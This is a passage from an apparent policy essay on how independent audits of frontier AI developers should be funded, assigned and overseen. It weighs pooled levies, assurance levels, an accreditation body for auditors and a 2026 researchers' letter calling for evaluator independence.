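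Suppose five developers each pay $2 million a year into a fund that supports five evaluators equally. If one developer is offended by a report and stops paying, the evaluator that wrote it loses $400,000, instead of the $2 million it would have lost under a direct contract. A compulsory levy would prevent even the smaller loss. Illinois already charges large developers a proportional share of the cost of administering its AI law, and it could collect audit fees in the same way.

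But a pooled fund helps only if someone other than the developer chooses the evaluator. If the developer chooses and the fund only pays, an evaluator with a reputation for strictness will get no assignments and therefore no money. Even if someone else chooses, evaluators would depend on developers for access, so pooling would change very little for those, such as METR, that already refuse developers' fees.

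Anthropic's framework would let the developer choose its evaluator, but it proposes that evaluators see the company's unredacted risk report, publish their own review of it and say whether the redactions were appropriate. The developer generally could not restrict what they published, except to protect confidential information. These terms would make it harder for a developer to hide an unfavourable finding, but they would not help if the evaluator chose not to look for one.

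### Assurance levels and an auditor of auditors

A favourable report can mislead readers who don't know how much the auditor was able to check. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make this clear. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions are mostly limited to a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. At the fourth level, they can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important.

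They consider the first level the best of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, so even the best audits today cannot rule out serious deception by the company.

The levels would stop a developer from presenting a four-day test as a thorough investigation. However, they only measure how well an auditor could have detected the truth, and don't show whether it had a reason to conceal what it found. A deeper audit may even increase the temptation, because the auditor has more to conceal. Higher levels of access therefore need stronger rules on independence.

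Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. This would prevent a developer from relying on an old result after changing its model. But more frequent audits would give the developer more chances to replace a strict auditor, unless the original auditor had a right to return.

Their most important proposal for keeping auditors honest is a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. If it also repeated a random sample of audits, it would have a real chance of catching lenient auditors before an accident or a whistleblower exposed them. They separately recommend that companies, donors, investors and insurers pay for independent analysis of the quality of audits.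 Analysts funded by AI companies would have the same conflict of interest as auditors paid by the companies they audit, so a levy would be a safer way to fund this work too.

Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are among the contributors to the proposal. They know the practical obstacles better than most legislators do, but auditors also have an interest in the rules they will work under. That is a reason for caution about the proposal, and the same applies to Anthropic's proposals.

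### The researchers' letter

In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators. Those who signed included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The signatories urged leading companies to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and who meaningfully disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also asked that several groups get the same access as the companies' own safety staff.

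Editorial control prevents a developer from softening a finished report, but the evaluator can still soften it while writing. Disclosure helps readers see which reports to doubt, but it doesn't make evaluators report more honestly. Having several groups examine the same model helps more, as long as they aren't all hoping the developer will invite them back.

The letter relies on companies to accept these conditions. Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, worries that companies may treat testing as a performance to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment is done only to satisfy the law, and that assessors then find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes.

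Both concerns make it more important who chooses the auditor. A developer that volunteers for an audit to win public trust has some reason to pick a respected auditor, while a developer that only needs the legally required report has more reason to pick the cheapest or most lenient one the law allows. If Illinois kept compulsory audits but assigned the auditors itself and paid them through its levy, developers could no longer choose auditors for their price or leniency.
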